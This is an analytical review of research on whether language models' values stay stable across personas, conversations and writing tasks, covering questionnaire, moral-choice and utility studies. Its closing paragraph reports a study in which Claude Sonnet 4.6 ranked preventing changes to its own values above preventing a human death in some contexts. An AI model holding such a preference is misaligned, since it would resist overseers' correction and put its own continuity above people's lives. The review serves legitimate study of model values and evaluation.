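| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.281 |
| Phi-4 | 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.026 |
| Dummy | −0.009 |

The best models score almost three times as high as Mixtral, the leader of 2024. They also exceed the human figures of 0.57 and 0.66, but for the reasons above that doesn't make them as stable as people. Their scores do show that the below-human scores of 2024 were specific to those models rather than typical of language models in general. Size isn't the only factor, since Qwen3-4B outscores the much larger Llama 4 Scout, and the largest Qwen3 model scores below Qwen3-32B.

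Mixtral's score is lower than the 0.43 and 0.50 in the paper because the test has become harder. The Flowers Team explains that the paper compared all the characters after one topic with all the characters after another, so if chess raised everyone's achievement score by the same amount, their ranking stayed the same. On the leaderboard, each persona usually gets its own randomly chosen topic. Joan of Arc and Elvis may be discussing different things, so any effect of topic can now change their ranking. Many of the conversations also start from Reddit posts and can run to 6,000 tokens, and in the chess and grammar conversations the other speaker plays a persona too. The population is also new. The gap between 0.43 and 0.81 therefore probably understates the progress, and the gap on the leaderboard, from 0.28 to 0.81, is the fairer comparison.

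High stability doesn't guarantee a realistic population. Even the personas that best keep their order don't yet have values that relate to one another as Schwartz's theory expects people's values to. On one of the indices the leaderboard uses to check this, psychologists consider a score above 0.90 acceptable. Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct has the highest score on the list at 0.845, and Mixtral has 0.467.

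The list has no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and few recent ones, the newest dating from around spring 2025. In the closest test that covers more recent closed models, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put questions based on the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, to 106 models in 625 scenarios and converted the answers to Schwartz's ten values. The spread of answers differed widely between models, with GPT-4.1 scoring 0.08 on their measure of dispersion and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.48. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the people of any country in the survey. Claude's higher figure doesn't establish that an unrelated conversation would change its priorities, because the scenarios change the background of the prompt rather than the topic of a preceding chat, and the dispersion includes variation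 between repeated answers.

### Conversations that move a model away from its default

Some topics may be more disruptive than others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Instead of giving the models a questionnaire, they recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, while the models answered as themselves and while they played hundreds of roles. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the network, and a model's position along it indicates how close it is to its default assistant character.

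Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the default when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They moved away from it when the user worked through emotional problems, as in therapy, discussed the nature of AI and its self-awareness, or asked for writing in a particular author's voice. In a separate test, models further from the default were more likely to answer harmful requests (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). However, Lu and colleagues point out that a model playing an angel can be as far from the default as one playing a demon.

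The study measured activations, not expressed values, so it doesn't show that a therapy-like chat would rearrange a model's Schwartz scores. But it does suggest that questionnaires could underestimate how far a conversation has moved a model. The user's most recent message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, and short, well-defined tasks kept the models near the default. A questionnaire item is a short, well-defined task and is always the last message before the answer, so it could pull a model back towards its default character just as the researcher measures it.

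## Changing the persona and asking for ratings

A persona prompt should change a model's ratings, unlike a chat about chess, but two research groups have reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether it does. Lee and colleagues concluded that models keep a default set of values whatever persona they receive. Costa and colleagues found that all their models changed their moral ratings from persona to persona. Both groups used the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so different questions can't explain the disagreement.

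Lee and colleagues ran their tests between April and June 2024 on seven models: three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. Each persona was a list of facts. One was a divorced 33-year-old Black Muslim man with children, born in Macao and living in Italy, who had the highest income level, no schooling beyond early childhood and a job running a farm. The researchers drew every attribute with equal probability, which gave them groups of similar size to compare but produced odd combinations like this one and an unrealistic population. The prompt told the model to think from this person's perspective and to choose a lettered option. Many replies contained more than a letter, so the researchers had Claude 3 Haiku extract the choice. One of them checked 89 of these extractions by hand and found that about 95% were correct for the values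 questionnaire and all were correct for the moral one.

On average, about 60% of a model's answers fell on a single option. In some cases more than 95% did.

Costa and colleagues described each persona in a sentence or so. They took 100 descriptions from a large collection that other researchers had generated, including a senior tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora and an iOS developer who loathes excessive typecasting. Few of the descriptions mention morals, but some of them changed the ratings a lot. These are average ratings across the 15 models, on the scale from 0 to 5, for three personas that the researchers singled out because they caused large shifts:

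| Persona | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Traditionalist who thinks Christmas belongs only in December | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Hardcore fan of the football club Galatasaray | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Skeptical statistician | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The traditionalist and the statistician differ by 3.4 points on purity, although neither description mentions purity. The models presumably inferred the ratings from what such people are usually like.

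Across all 100 personas, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest moral susceptibility (S = 1.04), about 1.6 times the lowest. Costa and colleagues name Llama 4 Scout as the least susceptible model in one place and GPT-4o Mini in another. In their detailed results the two are tied, with S = 0.667 (standard error 0.028) for Llama 4 Scout and 0.663 (standard error 0.039) for GPT-4o Mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave by far the most replies without a usable rating, about 1,900. Costa and colleagues left out personas without a complete set of ratings, so each model's S comes from a slightly different set of personas.

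Moral robustness, which measures how consistently a model repeats its ratings for the same persona, differed about 33-fold between models. The ratio is so large because the most robust models have almost no scatter in their repeated ratings. Measured as a ratio, robustness varies far more than susceptibility, but the two vary by similar amounts in points on the rating scale. The average scatter of repeated ratings ranges from 0.01 to 0.31 points, a gap of 0.30, and susceptibility ranges from 0.66 to 1.04, a gap of 0.38.

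### Why the same ratings can look rigid or pliable

Suppose that 60% of a model's personas rate a statement about care at 5, 25% at 4, 10% at 3 and 5% at 2. The inertia index is 0.42, close to the 0.46 that Lee and colleagues found for care, and 85% of the ratings are 4 or 5. But the standard deviation of the ratings is 0.86. If each persona always repeats its answer, this statement's susceptibility is higher than the average of 0.78 in the study by Costa and colleagues. It would be correct to report either that most personas agree or that they typically differ by almost a point, because the inertia index ignores how far away the exceptions are, while the standard deviation gives distant exceptions extra weight.

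Averaging scores across personas can also hide their effects, because opposite changes cancel out, such as religious personas raising purity and secular ones lowering it. Lee and colleagues found correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 between a model's ranking of the values without a persona and the ranking based on its average scores across personas. These correlations could be high even if individual personas changed the ranking considerably. Testing whether individual personas keep the default priorities would require correlating each persona's own ranking with the baseline, as Kovač and colleagues did for Mixtral.

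Zhang and colleagues call it *swing* when a model's answers change between repeats or after small changes in wording, and *rigidity* when the answers keep returning to the same stance and resist correction. They consider the two compatible, because answers can scatter around a fixed center. In their first demonstration, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose emojis for tweets, five times each at a temperature of 0.2, and gave inconsistent answers for more than half of the tweets. The researchers infer rigidity because the models were much more consistent than they were accurate. That is evidence of a repeated mistake on a task that isn't about values, and it tells us little about whether a model would resist a persona.

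How pliable a model seems also depends on what the researchers vary. When Zhang and colleagues varied the scenario around each question, Claude Opus 4.6 had six times the dispersion of GPT-4.1. When Costa and colleagues varied the persona, GPT-4.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.82 against 0.75). The studies used different Claude versions and questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it's a reason not to treat pliability as a single trait.

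### What a sample of people would have given

Lee and colleagues tested whether the concentration of answers was due to the particular personas they had drawn. They generated three sets of 200 personas and found that each model's results correlated at about 0.99 between sets. They concluded that the bias is in the models and does not depend on the personas.

But we would expect the same from people who disagree with one another. Suppose we split 400 people at random into two groups of 200 and compare the groups' average answers to each question. If the true averages have a variance of 1 across questions, and people's answers to any one question also have a variance of 1, then each group's average has an error variance of 1/200 = 0.005, and the two groups' averages should correlate at 1/(1 + 0.005) ≈ 0.995. Doubling the variance between people only lowers the correlation to 0.99.

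So the high correlations show that 200 personas are enough for a reliable average. They don't measure inertia, because they would be nearly as high if the personas disagreed strongly, just as two careful polls of a divided public get similar results. Lee and colleagues also cite the fact that the variance of the scores shrinks as they add personas, but this doesn't measure inertia either, because averages of larger samples always vary less.

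The 60% figure is better evidence, but we don't know how it compares with people, because neither Lee and colleagues nor Costa and colleagues calculated the same measures for a human sample. The closest substitute is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The 11 models mentioned earlier varied less than the people of any country, but ten others varied at least as much as the people of the most uniform country. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of the gap between a model and its closest country came from differences in average values rather than in spread.

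Even with human data, we'd have to decide how much a persona *should* change the answers. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues note that people usually differ much more within demographic groups than between them. Most of the variety in a real survey therefore comes from individual differences that age, income and occupation don't capture. A model that answers for the typical 50-year-old clerk and then for the typical 30-year-old farm worker should give similar answers, because those two people probably are similar. Perhaps the models in the study by Lee and colleagues didn't follow their personas, or perhaps the personas called for little change in the answers.

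### Care and fairness against loyalty, authority and purity

Both studies found that some moral foundations vary less across personas than others. The last column of this table averages Costa and colleagues' results over their 15 models, most of which are newer than the seven Lee and colleagues tested.

| Foundation | Inertia index (Lee and colleagues) | Share of answers on the top two options (Lee and colleagues) | Susceptibility (Costa and colleagues) |
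|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.46 | 89% | 0.63 |
| Fairness | 0.50 | 91% | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 68% | 0.89 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 66% | 0.86 |
| Purity | 0.17 | 62% | 0.98 |

The inertia index alone would be weak evidence for this pattern, because it pools the six questions on each foundation and can be low even if no persona changes an answer. Susceptibility doesn't have this problem because it is calculated separately for each question. Fairness was less susceptible than loyalty, authority and purity in all 15 models, and care was less susceptible than those three in all but GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

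Lee and colleagues suggest that training locks in care and fairness. A simpler explanation is that the models rate care and fairness near the top of the scale, where there is little room to move. If ratings from 0 to 5 have an average of m, their standard deviation can't exceed √(m(5 − m)). Without a persona, the models average 4.4 on fairness, so the maximum is about 1.6. For purity, with an average of 2.0, it is about 2.4. Dividing each susceptibility by its maximum gives 33% for care, 34% for fairness, 36% for loyalty, 34% for authority and 40% for purity. Most of the difference disappears, though the calculation is rough because it uses averages over whole foundations and assumes that the averages with personas are similar to those without. Training may have raised the models' default ratings of care and fairness without making those ratings more resistant to personas.

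Lee and colleagues also report that care and fairness moved least from the baseline, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. This holds on average, but in three of the six models for which they give separate figures, care or fairness moved more than at least one other foundation. For Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the divergence was 0.35 for fairness and 0.23 for loyalty.

On the Schwartz values, religion had the largest effect. Lee and colleagues analyzed it for three models: Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Command-R+ (from the company Cohere). The average tradition score was 2.48 for personas without a religion and ranged from 3.76 for Protestants to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. The largest difference between two groups was d = 1.42. If that is the difference between non-religious and Orthodox personas, the standard deviation was about 1.3 points, and the religious groups differed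 from each other by a d of at most about 0.4. Having a religion at all mattered more than which religion it was. One questionnaire statement is about following the customs of one's family or religion, so a model doesn't need detailed knowledge of Orthodox life to produce this effect.

The effects on other values were small and hard to compare. Lee and colleagues report the largest difference between any two groups. The eight religious categories make 28 pairs, so religion had many more chances to produce a large difference by accident than sex, which has only one pair. The gap between religion's effect on universalism (0.32) and that of sex (0.17) may therefore not be real. Religion's effect on tradition is too large to explain this way.

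### Personas that crowd together and exaggerate

Xiao and colleagues used much more detailed personas. They described each of the 1,144 personas by 26 attributes, including political views, hobbies and appearance. They tested eight models, most with 4 to 32 billion parameters, such as versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Developers had trained four of the eight further for role-play. The main test was a 44-item personality questionnaire, chosen because answers from 2,058 Americans were available for comparison.

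The researchers treated each respondent as a point in a space with 44 dimensions, one per item, and measured three things:

- *Coverage* is the share of human respondents who have at least one simulated persona nearby. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.80.
- *Uniformity* is measured by a statistic that is about 0.5 when points are scattered irregularly and approaches 1 when they form tight clumps. It was 0.57 for people and between 0.65 and 0.91 for seven of the eight models.
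- *Complexity* estimates in how many independent ways neighboring respondents differ. It was 14.4 for people and at most 7.3 for the same seven models.

The exception was MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model that had the lowest coverage. Its personas were varied and evenly spread, but their answers were mostly unlike those of any person in the sample. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity rose little and the personas clumped more.

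The models that followed their personas most faithfully exaggerated them. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits, and the researchers compared the scores of the high and low groups. For every model whose scores closely tracked the assigned levels (a correlation above 0.9), the average difference was more than 6 standard deviations (d > 6). Between real groups of people, d is usually 0.1 to 0.5, and psychologists already call 2 "huge." Qwen3-32B reached 13.7. Averages on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4 points, so a d of 13.7 requires a standard deviation below 0.3, which means that nearly all the personas with a high level of a trait must have given nearly the same answers.

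The comparison with humans isn't quite fair, because psychologists don't normally form groups by telling people to be extraverted. If they compared the most extraverted people with the least extraverted, they would also find a large d. But the people within each group would still differ from one another, which the simulated people barely do.

The study has no human data for its moral test, in which the personas rated 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. The models differed widely in how many of the five options their personas effectively used. Qwen3-4B's personas used 1.2, and in 17 scenarios they all gave the same answer. A model's answers can also vary much more on one questionnaire than on another. CoSER-Llama-8B's personas effectively used 4.3 options on the moral test but only 1.4 on the personality questionnaire, where they chose the middle option 84% of the time.

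Greater variety doesn't have to come from the personas, though, since a model that answered at random would use all five options equally. In every model, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral ratings, and Xiao and colleagues don't report how much of the rest would stay the same if each persona answered twice. Costa and colleagues separated the effect of personas from random variation by asking each question ten times.

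### Whether one respondent's values fit together

A simulated population could have a realistic spread on every value and still consist of unrealistic individuals. People who rate power highly rarely rate benevolence highly, and those who value novelty tend to value independence too. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reproduce these relationships. The study gave GPT-4, Gemini Pro, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire that divides his ten values into 19.

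Rozen and colleagues put all 57 items into one prompt, so the model could take its earlier answers into account when it gave the later ones. In the Gandalf experiment, the researchers asked each item separately. For each type of prompt, Rozen and colleagues had a model fill in the questionnaire 300 times. They then calculated how the 19 values correlated across the 300 responses and compared the result with data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

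They tried five types of prompt. One had no persona, another gave the model a title and surname, another gave it a few demographic facts and a hobby, and another gave it a short persona that the model had written itself. In the fifth, which they call *value anchoring*, they told the model to answer as a person for whom a particular value is important, such as protecting the environment from pollution. They took the descriptions of these values from a different questionnaire so that the model wouldn't see the same item twice.

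Without a persona, the correlations between values did not resemble those found in people. With value anchoring, they came much closer, and the 19 values formed roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts.

It's not surprising that the plain prompt failed. At a temperature of 0, one of the two settings, 300 runs of the same prompt are almost identical, and there can't be meaningful correlations without differences between respondents. At 0.7, the other setting, respondents differ by chance, so there's no reason for power scores to fall when benevolence scores rise. Value anchoring makes respondents differ in the very values that the questionnaire measures. The model's own contribution is to infer what else a person who cares about the environment would care about.

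A model needs this ability to produce the circle. But the researchers gave each respondent one value and tested whether the others followed, so the result mainly shows what the models know about human values. It doesn't mean that a model playing a farmer or Joan of Arc will have equally coherent priorities. On the Flowers Team's leaderboard, where the personas are characters, even the best models fall short of the usual standard for this kind of structure.

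### Does post-training cause the stability?

Costa and colleagues think that post-training largely determines how consistently a model repeats its ratings. Their main evidence is that robustness varies mostly by model family, meaning the developer. The Claude models were by far the most robust, the Gemini and GPT models were in the middle, and the DeepSeek, Grok and Llama models were at the bottom. Family accounted for 96% of the variance in the logarithm of R, compared with the 36% or so we'd expect by chance with 15 models in six families. Larger models were not systematically more robust than smaller ones.

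It doesn't identify the cause, though. Models from one developer usually have similar pre-training data and architectures as well as similar post-training, and they run on the same company's software. Some models also reason before they reply, and a new chain of reasoning for each repeat could scatter the ratings even at a low temperature. Lee and colleagues' results also follow model family less closely. Llama 3 70B had the highest average inertia on the moral foundations (0.47) and Llama 3 8B had the lowest (0.17), although Meta trained both.

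Costa and colleagues also conjecture that constitutional AI gives the Claude models a more precise idea of how each persona would judge a moral case. In this method, which Anthropic uses, a model repeatedly criticizes its own answers in light of written principles. In support, they note that the Claude models are about as susceptible to personas as other models, so they aren't simply ignoring the role. This rules out one alternative explanation but doesn't test the effect of constitutional AI.

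They attribute susceptibility to pre-training, because it varies little between models and doesn't clearly follow family. This inference is weaker. Family accounted for 54% of the variance in S, more than the 36% expected by chance, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). With only 15 models, this result is closer to inconclusive than to evidence that family doesn't matter. Post-training could also explain the similarity between models if all developers train them to follow instructions, including role instructions.

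Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can separate the two stages. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) did this for three pairs of models in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, although they measured activations instead of ratings. They started with personas that consisted only of an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background. At each step, they recorded activations while the models answered questions in character and calculated the average distance between the personas' activations.

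| Model | Version | Distance, age and gender only | Distance, all five attributes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 4.1 | 3.2 | −23% |
| Qwen3-8B | Post-trained | 7.8 | 3.6 | −54% |
| Qwen-72B | Base | 9.1 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Qwen-72B | Post-trained | 14.4 | 5.9 | −59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Base | 8.2 | 5.8 | −29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Post-trained | 14.2 | 6.4 | −55% |

Personas became more alike as they were described in more detail. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that post-training makes this collapse worse, because the percentage drop in distance between personas is about twice as large in the post-trained models. But the post-trained models' personas also start much further apart, and they end up about as far apart as the base models' personas. The table is equally consistent with post-training making models respond more strongly to simple personas and having little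 effect on how they handle detailed ones.

They also tested behavior by finding pairs of demographic groups that disagree strongly on political questions or moral dilemmas and checking whether the models' personas for those groups disagreed strongly too. The base models did at least as well as the post-trained ones in all six comparisons, but no model did well, with correlations between −0.30 and 0.30. Using only the pairs with the strongest disagreement limits how much the human disagreement can vary, which tends to weaken any correlation.

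Role-play training seems to narrow the range of personalities a model expresses. Coverage of human personalities fell from 0.47 to 0.16 when developers trained Llama 3.1 8B further on literary characters to make CoSER-Llama-8B. Xiao and colleagues saw a smaller drop, from 0.64 to 0.56, when they gave Qwen3-32B similar training. Both models were already post-trained before this training, so the researchers make no claim about post-training in general. They left out base models because these don't reliably follow persona instructions, and a failure to play the role would look the same as a lack of variety.

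Costa and colleagues' idea that pre-training sets susceptibility and post-training sets robustness therefore remains a hypothesis. The activation distances count somewhat against it. Post-training increased the distance between the simplest personas by 58% to 90%, which is hard to reconcile with susceptibility being fixed before post-training begins. This objection holds only if personas with more distant activations also give more different ratings, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not give their base and post-trained models a values questionnaire.

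## Changing the role and asking for choices

A persona can score every value highly on a rating scale, so some researchers have instead given models a role and asked them to judge a quarrel, choose whom to save or pick one of two outcomes.

### Who is to blame in a quarrel

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 real conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The researchers picked cases that had divided human judges evenly. A model playing a persona rated who was more to blame, from 1 (strongly the poster) to 5 (strongly the other people). This is still a rating, but of blame in a specific case instead of agreement with a general principle.

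Each persona combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Liu and colleagues drew 500 personas at random from all combinations, so old personas were about as likely as young ones to be left-wing or Brazilian, and a difference between the age groups can't come from their politics. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

Ideology and personality changed the verdicts most. Libertarian-left personas put the least blame on the author and authoritarian-right personas the most. Open and agreeable personas were more lenient, and conscientious ones were harsher. Older personas were slightly harsher than younger ones, male personas were harsher than female and non-binary ones, and Chinese personas were the harshest of six nationalities. Social class had no statistically significant effect.

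Most of these effects changed the amount of blame but not its direction. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a persona, slightly on the side of blaming the author. The average for every group of personas was also below 3 in GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, though Qwen3 behaved differently. Personas did disagree on individual cases, and Liu and colleagues later staged debates between pairs that had reached conflicting verdicts.

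Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of these effects. With 500 personas and 131 cases, each model gives 65,500 ratings. If every rating counts as a separate observation and ratings typically vary by a point, a gap of 0.02 points between two halves of the personas is already significant. The result for social class, which was not significant, is more informative, because any effect missed in a sample this large must be tiny.

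The attributes with the largest effects are also the ones that come closest to stating a moral outlook. Prompting a model to be an authoritarian right-winger nearly specifies how it should judge people who break rules, whereas a model prompted to be 50 years old has to infer the views of 50-year-olds, which vary. The large effect of religion on tradition scores fits this pattern.

### Whom a self-driving car should spare

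In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave models only two options in each scenario. They generated 10,000 scenarios like those in the Moral Machine, a 2018 online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everybody. The scenarios cover nine contrasts, such as young against old, many people against few, humans against pets, and high against low social status.

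The prompt began with a line such as "You are a progressive person" and told the model to mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona. The 14 personas formed seven opposed pairs: old and young, more and less educated, male and female, high and low income, conservative and progressive, very religious and not religious, Western and Eastern. The models were GPT-3.5 from June 2023, GPT-4o from May 2024 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model.

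For each contrast, the researchers calculated the share of choices that spared one side minus the share that spared the other. If a model saves the young person 75% of the time, its score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no preference, and a negative score means a preference for the old. With A and B as the scores of two opposed personas, the distance between them is

D = √( Σ (A_i − B_i)² )

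where the sum runs over the nine contrasts. For GPT-4o, the distance between the conservative and the progressive persona was 0.48, well above its distances for the other pairs. If the whole difference lay in one contrast, the two personas would differ by 24 percentage points in how often they spared one side. If it were spread evenly over all nine, they would differ by 8 points in each.

Much of the difference was in social status. The conservative persona tended to spare people of higher status, while the progressive persona tended to spare those of lower status, reversing GPT-4o's preference without a persona. This effect is stronger than in the Reddit cases, where personas mostly changed the degree of a judgment.

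People's answers in the original experiment depended much less on their politics. The largest differences were between age groups and between men and women, and every demographic group leaned the same way on all nine contrasts. Playing a progressive also made GPT-4o less like the people it was supposed to imitate. Without a persona, its scores were a distance of 0.85 from the average participant's. When it played a progressive, they were 1.16 from those of actual progressives, the worst match of its 14 personas. Xiao and colleagues found a similar exaggeration when their personas filled in personality questionnaires.

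The labels may explain part of the contrast with people. Participants in the Moral Machine placed themselves on a slider between conservative and progressive, and many stayed near the middle. A persona prompt with only one political adjective describes a more clear-cut political type than most of those participants were.

Chance also inflates the distance, because squared differences can't cancel out. If a model answered each of about 1,100 scenarios per contrast at random, two identical personas would be about 0.13 apart. GPT-4o's 0.48 is well above that. Llama 2's figures are less trustworthy because it gave a usable answer to only 7% of the scenarios as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person, compared with 93% without a persona. With so few answers, the conservative and progressive personas could be about 0.37 apart by chance. The scenarios in which Llama 2 chose may also differ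 from those in which it refused.

### The position from which a model decides

A model's role can also be to advise a person, act on their behalf or assess what somebody else did, and the model might favor a different option in each role. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) built a test that varies the model's role, the topic, the language and the temperature.

Every item describes a situation and offers two legitimate actions, which represent opposite ends of a value dimension. The items cover two dimensions from the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which political scientists use to compare countries. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on one end. The researchers tested 20 models, and 11 of them also in Russian and at a second temperature.

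A model's score could shift by more than 20% of the scale when the framing changed, but the models kept roughly the same order across roles, topics, languages and temperatures. The researchers measured this agreement with Kendall's W, which combines several rankings into one number:

W = 12 S / (m² (n³ − n))

Here n models are ranked under m conditions. We add up each model's ranks, and S is the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their average. W is 1 if all the rankings agree and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

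Suppose three models choose the secular option in 30%, 50% and 70% of cases in one role, and in 55%, 75% and 95% in another. Their ranks add up to 2, 4 and 6, so S = 8 and W = 96/96 = 1. The rankings agree perfectly, although every model chooses the secular option 25 percentage points more often in the second role. This is the combination of high rank-order stability and large mean-level change described earlier, but across models instead of personas. Such a test can reliably show which of two models is more secular, but predicting what one model will choose requires its score for the role it will actually have. Didenko and colleagues accordingly advise against reading a score without the mix of items that produced it.

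### From choices to utilities

The studies described so far sort choices into values that the researchers picked beforehand. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead asked whether a model's choices among 500 unrelated outcomes fit one consistent ranking. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented two at a time as observations about the state of the world, asked the model which implied state it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

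They turned the choices into numbers with a method from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It treats the value of an outcome as a bell curve with an average μ, called the outcome's utility, and a spread σ. Each choice works like one draw from each of the two curves, and the higher draw wins. The probability that x beats y is then

P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

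where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The fitting takes four steps:

1. Ask about a pair several times in both orders.
2. Record how often each outcome wins.
3. Search for the values of μ and σ that make all the recorded choices as probable as possible.
4. Check whether the fitted numbers also predict the winners of pairs that weren't used in the fit.

For example, suppose a model prefers x to y 76% of the time and y to z 76% of the time. If every σ is 1, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for x, y and z reproduce both results, and x should then beat z in 92% of trials. If the model instead prefers z to x, its choices form a cycle, and the predictions for new pairs will often be wrong.

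Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for 23 models. The fit improved as models became more capable, which they measured mostly by scores on a broad knowledge test. More capable models also had clearer preferences and fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random. The utilities of more capable models were also more alike. The researchers conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

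The low number of cycles is strong evidence that the choices are not random, but weaker evidence of a value system specific to the model, because many of the comparisons are easy. Almost any body of training text implies that it's better to cure a disease than to lose a little money, and a model that has learned such common judgments will order most outcomes consistently. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pre-training data makes the models' utilities converge.

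The more controversial results concern *exchange rates*, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. For each kind of good, the researchers found that utility grew with the logarithm of the quantity:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two goods have the same a, then one unit of the second is worth exp((b₂ − b₁)/a) units of the first. By this method, GPT-4o treated about ten lives in the United States as equal to one in Japan. Because the formula is exponential, a small change in either b can change the exchange rate a lot. With a = 0.3, a gap of 0.69 between the two values of b gives a rate of 10, and a gap of 0.90 gives 20.

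These results all come from one kind of prompt, a bare question without a role or a task. Mazeika and colleagues checked that the results held when they translated the question into seven languages, reworded it, relabeled the options or put unrelated text in front of it. None of these changes gives the model another task to do while it chooses.

### The same choices inside a writing task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) presented the choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or the script of a vlog (a video diary). They also used a neutral version with only the question. For the four writing tasks, they announced the task in a line at the top and, in a line after the two options, told the model to reason within the task before choosing. The model had up to 768 tokens for this reasoning. The overall patterns were the same when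 the model answered at once.

Five models made more than 1.2 million choices in two experiments. In the first, they compared 15 countries on questions such as which has better vibes, cooler people or a higher life expectancy. In the second, they chose between 50 outcomes in the style of Mazeika and colleagues, about human lives, money, animals, AI agency, world events and the model's own survival. Each context had its own set of utilities, which showed how far the ranking moved between contexts.

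| Model | Country comparisons between contexts that differ significantly (of 60) | Outcomes that change rank between at least two contexts | Largest over smallest utility ratio across contexts (median pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 3.68 |

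In the country experiment, 37% of comparisons between two contexts were statistically significant, against the 5% expected by chance. To check whether ordinary noise could explain this, the researchers varied the temperature and the wording of the question for Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the temperature made a significant difference in 5% of comparisons, and changing the wording did so in 10%.

Some of the changes can't be changes in values. Life expectancy has a right answer, and so, within limits, does which country is more democratic. Yet Claude's answers to these two questions differed significantly in 14 of 20 comparisons between contexts, against 19 of 40 for the four matters of taste. Perhaps Claude reasoned differently in a vlog than in an essay, or chose the more entertaining answer. The test may also pick up tiny differences in a model that answers consistently. The shifts were larger,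 however, on matters of taste. The researchers measured how much higher each model ranked the richer countries of the Global North than those of the Global South, a gap that could range from −7.5 to 7.5 places. It varied between contexts by an average of 0.4 places on the factual questions and 1.9 places on the others.

All five models shifted towards the Global South when they wrote a vlog script and towards the Global North in the neutral version, each relative to its own average. An audit that uses only the neutral version would therefore report a larger bias towards the North than the same model shows in other tasks.

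In the outcome experiment, the overall order hardly changed between contexts. The rankings from two contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, and the average outcome moved by 2.5 places out of 50. Trhlik and colleagues emphasize that 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. This is compatible with a stable order, because there are ten pairs of contexts in which an outcome can move and a move of a few places is enough to count. The broad ordering that Mazeika and colleagues describe, with saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above debt, held in every task.

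The fine ordering of outcomes did not stay stable across contexts. World events such as a nuclear war moved by 1.4 places on average, human lives by 2.9 and animals by 3.1. Most of the outcomes about human lives differ only in the region where one death is prevented or one year of life is added. Their utilities are presumably close together, so a small change can reorder them. For Qwen3, the rankings of these outcomes in the two least similar contexts correlated at only 0.42. The claim that GPT-4o values some nationalities above others depends on this kind of comparison. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, but their results are a reason to doubt that such an order would be the same in a news article and a school essay.

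When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to its own values or workings above preventing one death, for deaths in six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts. A safety test using only the neutral version would have missed this preference, and one using only the essay would have made it look general.

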